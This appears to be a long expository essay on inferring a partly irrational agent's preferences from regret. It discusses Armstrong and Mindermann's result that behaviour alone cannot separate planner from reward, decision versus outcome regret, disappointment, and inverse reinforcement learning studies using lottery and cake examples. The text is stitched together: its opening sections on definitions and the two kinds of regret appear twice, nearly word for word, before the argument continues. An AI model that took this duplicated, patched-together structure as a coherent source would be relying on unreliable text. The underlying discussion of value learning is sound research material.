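# Inferring a partly irrational agent's preferences from its regret about decisions

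## What is being inferred, and the two kinds of regret

Preference inference means working out what an agent wants from evidence about how it behaves. Economists do this when they use a person's purchases to estimate how much she values the goods. In machine learning, the task is called inverse reinforcement learning, where a program observes someone acting and looks for goals that would explain the actions. Most methods assume that the agent chooses what is best for it, apart from random errors. But people also make systematic errors. They misjudge odds, give in to impulses and plan too few steps ahead. An observer who treats every choice as a sign of what the person wants will mistake these errors for preferences.

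Regret is one possible source of the missing evidence. Suppose a woman buys a lottery ticket and says afterwards, "I knew it was wrong when I did it." The purchase alone suggests that she wanted the ticket more than the money, but her remark suggests that, by some standard she accepts, keeping the money was the better choice. She places the error at the moment of buying, before the draw, so she doesn't just regret losing. An observer can't safely conclude much more, because she may misremember what she knew or be trying to head off criticism, and she hasn't said what she would rather have done with the money.

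### Reward, policy and planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process without rewards. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and the agent's action. "Markov" means that these probabilities do not also depend on earlier states or actions. In the lottery case, the starting state is standing at the counter, the actions are buying a ticket and walking on, and buying leads to a win with some small probability.

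A *reward function*, R, represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. A *policy*, π, is the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. The *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's biases and errors. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function, while a short-sighted planner returns the policy that looks best one step ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann write this relation as p(R) = π. A *planner–reward pair*, (p, R), is a candidate explanation of an agent, and it is compatible with the agent's behaviour if p(R) equals the policy the observer sees.

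Let the ticket cost 2 and pay 1,000 with probability 1/1,000. At least three pairs fit the purchase:

- The woman plans perfectly, and her reward function includes excitement worth 1.50 to her. Buying is then worth 1 − 2 + 1.50, a gain of 0.50.
- She cares only about money, but her planner treats a chance of 1/1,000 as if it were 1/400. The ticket seems to be worth 2.50, so again she expects to gain 0.50.
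- She cares only about money and knows the odds, but at shop counters she acts on impulse.

Her remark, if sincere, is evidence against the explanation that she bought tickets for the excitement. It is also evidence against the explanation that she misjudged the odds, since someone who overrated her chances would not have known at the time that buying was wrong. So a single sentence of regret can carry information about both the planner and the reward function. But to use that information, the observer must assume something about how her words relate to her wants, and he can't learn this by watching her buy tickets. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative.

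A *partly irrational agent* is one whose policy is optimal for its own reward function in some situations but not in others. The woman may handle her rent and savings well and still make bad decisions at the counter.

*Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the reward function, up to differences that do not matter. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, does not change the ranking of policies, so the data need not settle these differences. Other ambiguities matter but can be resolved with more observation. Two reward functions may recommend the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another, and an observer who watches a perfectly rational agent in enough environments can tell them apart. An agent's errors create a harder ambiguity, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove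 that behaviour alone cannot resolve it, even for an observer who favours simple explanations.

### Expressed and computed regret

The literature uses the word "regret" for a feeling and for a subtraction. *Expressed regret* is regret that an agent feels and shows in words, face or behaviour. *Computed regret* is the value an agent lost by not acting optimally, and someone has to calculate it from an assumed reward function. Write V(π, R) for the total reward, scored by R, that an agent can expect if it follows policy π, and V(best, R) for what it could expect from the best policy available. Then

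Reg(π, R) = V(best, R) − V(π, R).

The result is never negative, and it is zero when no other policy would have done better. This kind of regret can exist without anyone feeling it. When Armstrong and Mindermann warn of wrong explanations that "lead to high regret", they mean the value people would lose if a machine pursued the wrong reward function on their behalf.

Computed regret cannot be calculated until somebody chooses R. If the woman enjoys tickets as much as the first explanation supposes, the computed regret of buying is 0 and that of walking on is 0.50. If she cares only about money, buying has a computed regret of 1 and walking on has none. The number therefore follows from a hypothesis about her preferences and cannot by itself be evidence for one. Its units are also arbitrary, because multiplying R by ten multiplies every regret by ten. An observer can record expressed regret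 without knowing R, but it has no fixed unit and no guaranteed connection with lost value. To infer preferences, we need both kinds of regret. We work out where the agent went wrong under each candidate reward function, then see which candidate matches the regret that the agent shows.

How well the two kinds of regret match is partly an empirical question, and the early evidence is not very encouraging. *Regret Aversion in Reason-based Choice* (Connolly and Reb, 2011) describes two research traditions that developed separately. Economists infer the strength of regret from choices between gambles, aided by intuitions about their own feelings, whereas psychologists ask people how much regret they would feel. A 2006 study by Connolly and Butler used both methods on the same people. Adding participants' reports of the emotions they expected improved predictions of their choices between real-money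 gambles, but the reports agreed only modestly with the pattern of regret that an economic model implied. It would be unwise to treat a regret rating as a direct measure of the regret variable in economic models.

### Blame for the choice, sorrow at the result

*Decision regret* is regret at having chosen badly given what one knew at the time. *Outcome regret* is regret that another option would have turned out better, however sound the choice was. An agent can feel either kind, and either can also be calculated. Decision regret is the expected value of the best option, using the probabilities the agent had, minus the expected value of the option it took. Outcome regret, calculated once the uncertainty has resolved, is the value that the best option in hindsight would have produced minus the value the agent got.

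The formula for Reg above averages over luck, so it measures decision regret if the agent knew the probabilities in the model. If a misprint had led the buyer to believe that her chance was 1/100, she would have expected to gain 8. Her purchase would still have a regret of 1 under the true odds, even though she did nothing wrong given what she knew. In longer problems, the formula also adds up every later error in the policy, so an observer who wants the regret of one choice has to isolate that choice first.

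Economists began with outcome regret, which comes from comparing what is with what might have been. In 1982 David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed regret theory, in which people choosing between gambles foresee the regret that each option might bring and try to avoid it. In *Regret, recrimination and rationality*, Sugden (1985) argued that this comparison was incomplete, because the intensity of regret may also depend on how far the person "blames himself for his original decision". He accepted that leaving out self-blame was a useful simplification for many problems, but he also thought it a serious obstacle to developing the theory. Vravosinos (2025) quotes Sugden's passage on self-blame at the start of *Regret, blame, and division of responsibility in games*.

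Connolly and Zeelenberg (2002) later made the split explicit in *Regret in Decision Making*. They proposed decision justification theory, which divides regret into a component that comes from comparing the outcome with something better and a component of self-blame for a poor choice. Connolly and Reb explain that the outcome component depends on a reference point, such as the result of the rejected option, the status quo, the expected result or what somebody else received, while self-blame depends on whether the person thinks the decision was well justified. In one study, people expected a football coach who changed his team and then lost to feel more regret than a coach who left the team alone and lost, but only if the team had been winning before. After a run of defeats, they expected more regret from the coach who had changed nothing. In another study, people expected a mother whose vaccination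 decision turned out badly to feel less regret if she had thought carefully and consulted several doctors than if she had decided casually.

Self-blame is the nearest thing in this literature to felt decision regret, though I would not treat them as the same.

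## What is being inferred, and the two kinds of regret

Preference inference means working out what an agent wants from how it behaves. Economists do this when they use a person's purchases to estimate how much she values the goods. In machine learning, the task is called inverse reinforcement learning. A program observes someone's actions and looks for the goals that would explain them. Most methods assume that the agent picks what is best for it, apart from random errors. But people also make systematic errors, such as misjudging odds, giving in to impulses and planning too few steps ahead. An observer who treats every choice as a sign of what the person wants will mistake these errors for preferences.

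Regret is one candidate for the missing evidence. Suppose a woman buys a lottery ticket and says afterwards, "I knew it was wrong when I did it." The purchase alone suggests that she wanted the ticket more than the money it cost. Her remark suggests that, by some standard she accepts, keeping the money was the better choice. She also places the error at the purchase, before the draw, so she isn't just complaining that the ticket lost. An observer can't safely conclude much more, because she may misremember what she knew or be trying to avoid criticism, and she doesn't say what she would rather have done with the money.

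### Reward, policy and planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) set out a vocabulary for this problem. They model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process without rewards, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. In the lottery case, the starting state is standing at the counter, the actions are buying and walking on, and buying leads to a win with some small probability.

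A *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each situation and action, and represents what the agent wants. A *policy*, π, is the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. The *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's biases and errors. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function, while a short-sighted planner returns the policy that looks best one step ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann write this relation as p(R) = π. A *planner–reward pair*, (p, R), is one candidate explanation of an agent, and is compatible with the agent's behaviour if p(R) equals the observed policy.

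Let the ticket cost 2 and pay 1,000 with probability 1/1,000. At least three pairs fit the purchase:

- The woman plans perfectly, and her reward function includes excitement worth 1.50 to her. Buying is then worth 1 − 2 + 1.50, a gain of 0.50.
- She cares only about money, but her planner treats a chance of 1/1,000 as if it were 1/400. The ticket seems to be worth 2.50, so again she expects to gain 0.50.
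- She cares only about money and knows the odds, but at shop counters she acts on impulse.

Her remark, if sincere, counts against the explanation that she buys tickets for the excitement. It also counts against the explanation that she misjudged the odds, since someone who overrated her chances would not have known at the time that buying was wrong. So one sentence of regret can be evidence about the planner as well as the reward function. But to use it, the observer must assume something about how her words relate to her wants, and can't get that assumption from watching her buy tickets. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative.

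A *partly irrational agent* is one whose policy falls short of the best policy for its own reward function in some situations but not all. For example, the woman may manage her rent and savings well but still choose badly at the counter.

*Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the reward function, up to differences that do not matter. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, does not matter because it does not change the ranking of policies. Other ambiguities matter, but more observation can resolve them. Two reward functions may recommend the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another, so an observer who watches a perfectly rational agent in enough environments can tell them apart. The agent's errors create a harder ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that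 behaviour alone cannot resolve it, even for an observer who favours simple explanations.

### Expressed and computed regret

The literature uses the word "regret" for a feeling and for a subtraction. *Expressed regret* is regret that an agent feels and shows in words, face or behaviour. *Computed regret* is the value an agent lost by not acting optimally, and someone has to calculate it from an assumed reward function. Write V(π, R) for the total reward, scored by R, that an agent can expect if it follows policy π, and V(best, R) for what it could expect from the best policy available. Then

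Reg(π, R) = V(best, R) − V(π, R).

The result is never negative, and it is zero when no other policy would have done better. It does not depend on anyone feeling regret. When Armstrong and Mindermann warn of wrong explanations that "lead to high regret", they mean the value that people would lose if a machine pursued the wrong reward function on their behalf.

Computed regret is undefined until somebody chooses R. If the woman enjoys tickets as much as the excitement explanation requires, buying has a computed regret of 0 and walking on has a computed regret of 0.50. If she cares only about money, the figures are 1 for buying and 0 for walking on. The number therefore follows from a hypothesis about her preferences and cannot by itself be evidence for one. Its units are also arbitrary, because multiplying R by ten multiplies every computed regret by ten. An observer can record expressed regret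 without knowing R, but it has no fixed unit and may not correspond to the value lost. Inferring preferences from regret requires both kinds. The observer works out where the agent went wrong under each candidate reward function, then sees which candidate best matches the regret the agent shows.

Early evidence suggests that felt regret may not follow any formula closely. Connolly and Reb (2011), in *Regret Aversion in Reason-based Choice*, describe two research traditions. Economists infer the strength of regret from choices between gambles and from intuitions about their own feelings, while psychologists ask people how much regret they would feel. A 2006 study by Connolly and Butler combined the methods and found that adding people's reports of the emotions they expected improved predictions of their choices between real-money gambles. But the reports agreed only modestly with the pattern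 of regret that an economic model predicted, so it would be unwise to treat a regret rating as a direct measure of the regret in an economist's model.

### Blame for the choice, sorrow at the result

*Decision regret* is regret at having chosen badly given what one knew at the time. *Outcome regret* is regret that another option would have turned out better, even if the choice was sound. An agent can feel either kind, and an observer can calculate both. Calculated decision regret is the expected value of the best option, using the probabilities the agent had, minus the expected value of the option it took. Calculated outcome regret is the value the best option would have produced minus the value the agent got, so the observer must know the result first.

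The formula for Reg averages over luck, so it measures decision regret, provided the agent knew the probabilities in the model. If a misprint had led the buyer to believe her chance was 1/100, she would have expected to gain 8. Her purchase would still have a regret of 1 under the true odds, even though she did nothing wrong given what she knew. In longer problems, the formula also adds up every later error in the policy, so an observer who wants the regret of one choice has to isolate that choice first.

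Economists began with outcome regret. In 1982 David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed regret theory, in which people choosing between gambles foresee the regret that each option might bring and try to avoid it. In *Regret, recrimination and rationality*, Sugden (1985) argued that regret involves more than a comparison between what is and what might have been. Its intensity, he wrote, may also depend on how far the person "blames himself for his original decision" (quoted as the epigraph to Vravosinos (2025), *Regret, blame, and division of responsibility in games*). Sugden accepted that leaving out self-blame was a useful simplification for many problems, but he also thought it a serious obstacle to developing the theory.

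The psychologists Connolly and Zeelenberg later made the split explicit in *Regret in Decision Making* (2002), which proposed decision justification theory. The theory divides regret into a component that comes from comparing the outcome with a reference point and another that consists of self-blame for a poor choice. According to Connolly and Reb, the reference point may be the result of the rejected option, the status quo, the expected result or what somebody else received, and self-blame depends on whether the person thinks the decision was well justified. In one study, people expected a soccer coach who changed a winning team and then lost to feel more regret than a coach who left the team alone. After a run of defeats, they expected more regret from the coach who had done nothing. In another study, people expected a mother whose vaccination decision turned out badly to feel less regret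 if she had thought carefully and consulted several doctors than if she had decided casually.

Self-blame is the closest concept in this literature to felt decision regret, but the two only roughly correspond. Self-blame depends on whether a person can justify the decision to herself, and she can often do that by appealing to convention. For example, people expect an entrepreneur who switches investments and loses to feel less regret than one who loses by keeping the same investment, because switching is normal for entrepreneurs. That norm doesn't determine whether switching was best for that entrepreneur's reward function.

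Some evidence suggests that self-blame depends on what people themselves consider sound reasoning. Connolly and Reb studied two effects. In the select/reject effect, people asked to select a job more often choose the one with very good and very bad features, but people asked to reject a job also more often reject that one, so the preference depends on the wording of the task. In the most-important-attribute effect, people choose between two equally attractive options by taking the one that does better on the attribute they care about most. Thirty-two students rated the select/reject pattern as much less reasonable than the tie-break (3.26 against 1.86 on a five-point scale where higher means less reasonable). When the researchers then prompted people to consider possible regret before choosing, the select/reject effect vanished and the tie-break effect grew stronger. Anticipated self-blame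 predicted the preferences in both cases. However, this is regret that people foresee, and it concerns their standards for deciding. An observer would still have to connect those standards to what people want.

Self-blame also shrinks when there is someone else to blame. Vravosinos models this for two players with the formula

regret = α × max{best − [β × blame + (1 − β) × actual], 0}.

Here "actual" is what the player got, "best" is what she would have got from her best reply to the other player's move, and "blame" is what she would have got if the other player had made his own best reply to her move. The blame payoff counts only if it exceeds what she got. The number α measures how strongly she feels regret, and β measures how readily she blames. Suppose two hunters each gain 1 if both hunt stag, a hunter who hunts stag alone loses 1, and a hunter who hunts hare gets 0. She hunts stag and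 he hunts hare. Her actual payoff is −1, her best reply would have given her 0, and the blame payoff is 1. Her regret is α if β = 0 but 0 if β = 1/2, although her choice and her loss are the same. In Vravosinos's experiment, participants who blamed the other player more reported less regret. An observer who assumed that people reporting little regret were content would misjudge these participants.

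### Disappointment

Either kind of regret is easy to confuse with disappointment. In *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies*, Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues (2000) distinguish the emotions by what the person compares the result with. Regret comes from comparing it with what another choice would have brought, and disappointment from comparing it with what the same choice would have brought had the world turned out differently, usually as expected. Their example has five equally likely states of the world. One action pays $250, $100, $100, $0 and $50 across the states, and the other pays $0, $250, $100, $100 and $50. If someone takes the first action and the second state occurs, she gets $100 where the other action would have paid $250, so her outcome regret is 150. If she takes the second action and the fifth state occurs, she is disappointed with her $50 but has nothing to regret,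 because the first action would also have paid $50.

Both actions pay $100 on average (the article's figure of $125 is an arithmetic error), so neither choice can be a mistake for a person who values money linearly. Decision regret is 0 in all ten combinations of action and state, while outcome regret can be as high as 250.

Regret and disappointment also feel different. In a study that Zeelenberg and colleagues review, participants recalled an episode of intense regret or intense disappointment and rated the feelings, thoughts and urges that went with it from 1 to 9. The feeling that they should have known better averaged 7.32 for regret and 5.75 for disappointment, and the urge to kick themselves averaged 7.11 for regret and 5.16 for disappointment. Disappointed people felt more powerless. Thoughts of a lost opportunity were about equally strong in both. Self-blame seems to distinguish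 remembered regret from disappointment more than the lost opportunity does. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to treat reports of "regret" as regret about a decision, although people may blame themselves more in episodes of intense regret than in milder ones.

Connolly and two colleagues argued in 1997 that regret does not depend on responsibility. Zeelenberg, van Dijk and Manstead (1998), in *Reconsidering the Relation between Regret and Responsibility*, responded by giving sixty Dutch undergraduates a version of the story used in the 1997 experiments, in which a student called Alan moves from an excellent section of a course to a mediocre one. Half read that a computer had moved him, and half read that he had chosen to move. They rated his regret at 7.23 out of 9 when he had chosen to move and 3.53 when the computer had moved him. They rated his disappointment lower when he had chosen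 (6.10) than when the computer had moved him (7.43). Ratings of his happiness barely differed. Since the 1997 experiments had mostly relied on happiness ratings, Zeelenberg and colleagues concluded that the measure had been too general to detect regret.

However, a person can be responsible for a bad result without having made an error. The Alan who chose did so after a great deal of research and discussion with other students, so he made no obvious mistake in deciding, but participants still rated his regret at 7.23. Bringing about a bad result oneself seems to be enough for regret. The Alan whom the computer moved had made no decision at all, yet participants rated his regret higher than that of a student whom the computer had moved up from a worse section (2.10). These are guesses about fictional students, but they suggest that an observer who treats every expression of regret as an admission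 of error will infer too many errors.

### The ticket, worked through

The earlier ticket costs 2 and pays 1,000 with probability 1/1,000. We assume reward is linear in money, so each extra unit is worth as much as the last. Buying loses 1 on average, and not buying loses nothing. In the table, disappointment is how far the outcome falls below the average payoff of the person's own choice.

| | Money gained | Decision regret | Outcome regret | Disappointment |
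|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer who wins | 998 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer who loses | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-buyer whose number came up | 0 | 0 | 998 | 0 |
| Non-buyer whose number did not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The winner and the loser made the same mistake, but the winner is unlikely to admit it, and few others will point it out because people tend to judge decisions by their results. The person with the largest regret in the table chose correctly. An observer who heard her express that regret and mistook it for decision regret would conclude that she wanted to gamble.

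Outcome regret can still be evidence, because luck averages out over many draws. A buyer's outcome regret averages 0.999 × 2, or 1.998, and a non-buyer's averages 0.001 × 998, or 0.998. The difference is exactly 1, the decision regret of buying. This holds in general, because both averages measure the distance from the same best result in hindsight, which cancels in the subtraction. But the observer needs many cases of both choices, and the regret people express would have to be proportional to what they missed.

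Regret also depends on what people find out. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026), in *Regret in Games*, define regret as the gap between what a player gets and what he believes he would have got by choosing differently. Someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket and never hears the winning number believes that a ticket would have lost him 1 on average, so he has nothing to regret. In one of their examples, a man has a job offer that is about to lapse and doesn't know whether he would get a better one elsewhere. If he minds regret enough, he turns the offer down when he will later learn whether he would have got a better one, and takes it when he won't.

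Foreseen regret of this sort can change whether buying the ticket was a mistake. Suppose the woman plays the same number every week, so that she would notice if it came up without her. If her dislike of regret is proportional to its size, skipping a week remains the better choice. Battigalli and colleagues cite the general result that, for a single decision-maker, a linear dislike of regret leaves choices the same as in ordinary expected utility theory. If her dislike instead grows with the square of the regret, a weight of little more than 0.001 on the squared regret is enough to make the ticket worth its price, because the average squared regret is about 4 for buying and about 996 for not buying. If the wish to escape regret is part of her reward function, she then chose well and her decision regret is 0, but if it is a quirk of her planner, she made the same mistake as every other buyer.

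## Theory: why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Watching the lottery player buy more tickets won't settle whether her dread of missing a win belongs to her reward function or her planner, because both explanations predict the same purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem is general. They assume an observer who knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. This observer has nothing left to learn by watching, but must still split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

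### Any reward function fits any policy

Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The one-line proof takes p to be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The theorem also has a converse, that every planner able to produce π does so for some reward function. Observing the policy therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only the planners that cannot produce π for any reward function.

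Saying "I wish I hadn't" is also an action, so it is part of the policy, and for any reward function there is a planner that makes the person say it. An observer therefore needs a normative assumption to use regret as evidence.

Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further premise. In terms of probability, the chance of seeing policy π if the reward function is R is

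P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p.

The observer can't calculate this without P(p), a prior view of how likely each planner is, and the behaviour doesn't supply one.

Suppose Tom eats a slice of cake every night. A sensible explanation might be that the cake gives him pleasure worth 0.4 in the evening and does him harm worth 0.6 later, but his planner counts later harm at half its value. Eating looks like a gain of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 when it is really a loss of 0.2. Call this pair (p, R). Armstrong and Mindermann build three more pairs out of the policy alone, and call them degenerate:

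- *An indifferent planner with zero reward.* Tom wants nothing, and his planner would make him eat cake whatever he wanted.
- *A greedy planner with a reward for whatever he does.* The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function gives 1 to eating cake at night, 0 to not eating it, and likewise 1 to whatever Tom does in every other situation.
- *The negative of the greedy pair.* The reward function gives −1 to whatever Tom does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

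An observer can also apply a sign flip to the sensible pair, reversing both the planner and the reward function. Let −p be the planner that does what p would do if the reward function's sign were reversed, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) fits the behaviour whenever (p, R) does. Under the flipped pair, Tom dislikes the taste of cake and welcomes the harm.

| Explanation | What Tom wants | Value lost by eating, per night | What a helper should do |
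|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible pair (p, R) | Pleasure, but health more | 0.2 | Take the cake away |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy planner | To do whatever he does | 0 | Let him eat |
| Negative of the greedy pair | To do anything else | 1 | Take the cake away |
| Flipped pair (−p, −R) | Harm, despite the taste | 0 | Keep the cake coming |

The flip also swaps Tom's successes and mistakes. Paying his rent is a success on the sensible account but a mistake on the flipped one, and eating the cake changes from a mistake to one of his few successes.

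A helper who picks the wrong row can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever policy π the helper follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Under some reward function, the helper's policy has at least half the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward function. To see why, take the reward function R with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, and flip its sign to get −R. The helper's regret under R is its distance from the top of that gap, and its regret under −R is its distance from the bottom. The two regrets add up to the whole gap, so at least one is half the gap or more.

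Suppose a machine decides each night whether Tom gets cake, and rewards run from −1 to 1. The worst possible regret is 2, which occurs when one option is worth 1 to him, the other is worth −1, and the machine picks the wrong one. With those rewards, a machine that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1, and no policy can guarantee a lower average. This bound doesn't show how likely the worst case is. Anyone who thinks Tom probably doesn't want to harm himself is relying on a prior.

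### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Plenty of problems look hopeless in this way and turn out not to be. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and scientists get by with the simple ones. Perhaps the observer should likewise pick the simplest planner–reward pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument runs as follows:

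1. Applying p to R gives π. A program for any compatible pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with a short addition, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A short recipe turns the policy into each degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, the recipe is "ignore the reward function and follow π". The degenerate pairs are therefore not much more complex than the policy.
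3. It follows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest pairs that fit.

The length of the shortest program for a pair depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if turning a compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its own negative, never lengthens the shortest program by more than c. For such a language, they prove that the complexity of each degenerate pair is within c of that of the simplest compatible pair (Proposition 7), and that the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c (Proposition 8). These results mean little unless c is small, and someone could design a language in which "0" stands for Tom's sensible pair and every rival takes a million digits. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. They argue that finding a largest value, reversing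 a sign and ignoring an input are all short operations in ordinary languages. This seems fair.

But a pair that is only slightly longer than the simplest one can still be much less probable. If each extra bit of length halves a pair's prior probability, a pair that is 10 bits shorter than another is about 1,000 times as probable. So if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, a preference for simplicity might still pick it out from the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible pair is well above the minimum length, but this is their Conjecture 9, which they don't claim to prove.

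They offer three reasons. First, a sensible pair determines how far Tom falls short in every situation, whereas the degenerate pairs give a loss of 0 everywhere or 1 at every step, and real biases are intricate. In experiments by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements of rationality vary with the judge. When Slovic and Tversky asked people in 1974 about the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles on which many people violate expected utility theory, respondents disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair would therefore have to contain information about the judge that Tom's policy doesn't contain. Third, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for inferring what people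 want from their behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

These reasons leave a gap, because a pair can be complicated and contain information that the policy lacks, yet still be the shortest way to generate the policy. To close the gap, somebody would have to show that a shorter program could produce Tom's behaviour without anything resembling his wants and plans. That may well be true of brains, but the pair's complexity alone doesn't prove it.

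The sign flip doesn't depend on the conjecture. A program that minimises is about as long as one that maximises, and a list of costs is as long as a list of benefits, so simplicity gives hardly any reason to think that Tom values health over harm. More observation doesn't help either, because the two pairs always predict the same actions. A physicist who is unsure how to divide an explanation between laws and starting conditions can set up new starting conditions and see whether the laws still hold, but nobody can give Tom a new reward function and watch the same planner work on it.

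Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a planner that combines the indifferent planner in some situations with the greedy one in the rest could still meet that requirement.

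A comment on *Reward learning summary* proposes scoring each planner by the average reward it would earn on randomly chosen reward functions. It treats high-scoring planners as more probable, on the grounds that evolution would favour them. This makes planners that ignore or reverse their reward function much less probable. However, a perfectly rational planner has the highest score, and it fits Tom's behaviour if his reward function rewards whatever he does. Unless something else counts against that reward function, the observer will conclude that Tom eats cake because he wants to, which is what many economists would assume from the start.

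### Assuming the form of the mistake

Researchers usually respond by assuming what kind of mistake people make, then inferring their preferences and the size of the mistake together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

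The agents discount hyperbolically, so they divide the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to the agent now, so it takes $100 today instead. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes its mind on day 30. A *naive* agent does not foresee this reversal, while a *sophisticated* agent does and plans around it. The agents may also have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed shop is open, and their choices include some random noise.

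In one simulated walk, an agent sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where it started, so if it wanted doughnuts all along, it took a poor route. The program infers that either the agent's choices are very noisy, or it is naive and values the café slightly more than the doughnuts. In another test, the agent ends up with doughnuts on two walks out of three, and the program still gives a probability of 0.59 that it prefers the café. A program that leaves out time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts from the same walks.

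Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people two earlier trips to the café, then asked them to rate explanations of such walks. People gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. The program's inferences therefore somewhat resemble people's, but this can't show that either are right, because people rely on assumptions too. The program avoids the sign flip because its set of possible agents doesn't include a perverse planner. It would also need more data than Tom's record of nightly cake. If he sometimes took a longer way home to avoid the bakery, the program could use the detour as evidence that he wanted to resist.

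An observer who knows the form of a person's mistakes can learn from them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of error, including short-sightedness, optimism and the illusion of control. They used simulations partly because an experimenter cannot independently know what real people want. In small random problems with 64 candidate reward functions, seven of the eight errors, at some strength, let an observer with the correct model learn more than it would from a perfectly rational person.

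Their driving example shows how this can happen. The driver has one of four possible reward functions, which differ in how much speed matters. A driver who looks seven steps ahead merges between two cars under all four, so the observer learns almost nothing about which one the driver has. The observer's log loss (lower is better) is 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing among four equally likely options. A driver who looks only three steps ahead merges if speed matters little and leaves the road to overtake if it matters a lot, so the observer's loss falls to 0.690.

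The benefit depends on having the right model. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who treated a systematically biased person as noisy could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. But a rough model was often good enough. An observer who knew the kind of error but not its strength usually did better than one who assumed noise, and confusing two forms of short-sightedness did limited harm. These results come from simulated people whose errors were on the researchers' own list, so they show how much a correct assumption helps but not how to find one.

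Armstrong says in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that a program can't also learn the form of the bias without more assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 2019 attempt in which the program starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a biased agent. They call the approach promising, but it has to assume that people are not too far from noisily rational.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) come closest to the experiment that seemed impossible with Tom. They tell people which reward function to pursue, then estimate their rationality level, β, from how well people pursue it. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect choice. In their model of a choice between two options, the odds of picking the better one are e^(βΔ) to 1, where Δ is the difference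 in reward.

Suppose Tom now eats cake on 90 nights out of 100. The odds are 9 to 1, so βΔ is about 2.2. If β = 1, cake is worth 2.2 more to him than no cake, and if β = 2, it is worth 1.1 more. An observer can learn only the product βΔ from these choices. If the observer first has Tom play a few games for points, they can estimate β from the games and divide βΔ by it to find Δ.

In the experiments, the researchers fitted β using five pieces of feedback on each of four assigned reward functions. This made their estimates of unknown rewards more accurate than assuming β = 1, especially when people chose badly. It also helped when the simulated people had systematic biases that no value of β describes exactly. Overestimating β was worse than underestimating it, because an observer who takes someone for a more careful chooser than she is can nearly rule out her true reward function after one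 mistake. If she picks an option worth 1 less than the best one, the probability of that choice under her true reward function is at most e^(−β), which is 0.37 for β = 1 and 0.007 for β = 5.

The theorem still applies, because Tom's play does not prove that he has adopted the points as his goal, or that he plans his evenings the way he plans a game. Ghosal and colleagues have to assume both. The second assumption looks doubtful, since Tom may play carefully and still use poor judgement when there is a cake in front of him.

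### Alice at the poker table

All these methods treat the agent as a mapping from situations to actions. Two agents can behave identically but work differently inside, and Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show that this difference may be relevant to what each agent wants. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* contains an earlier version of the example and credits it to Xavier O'Rourke.

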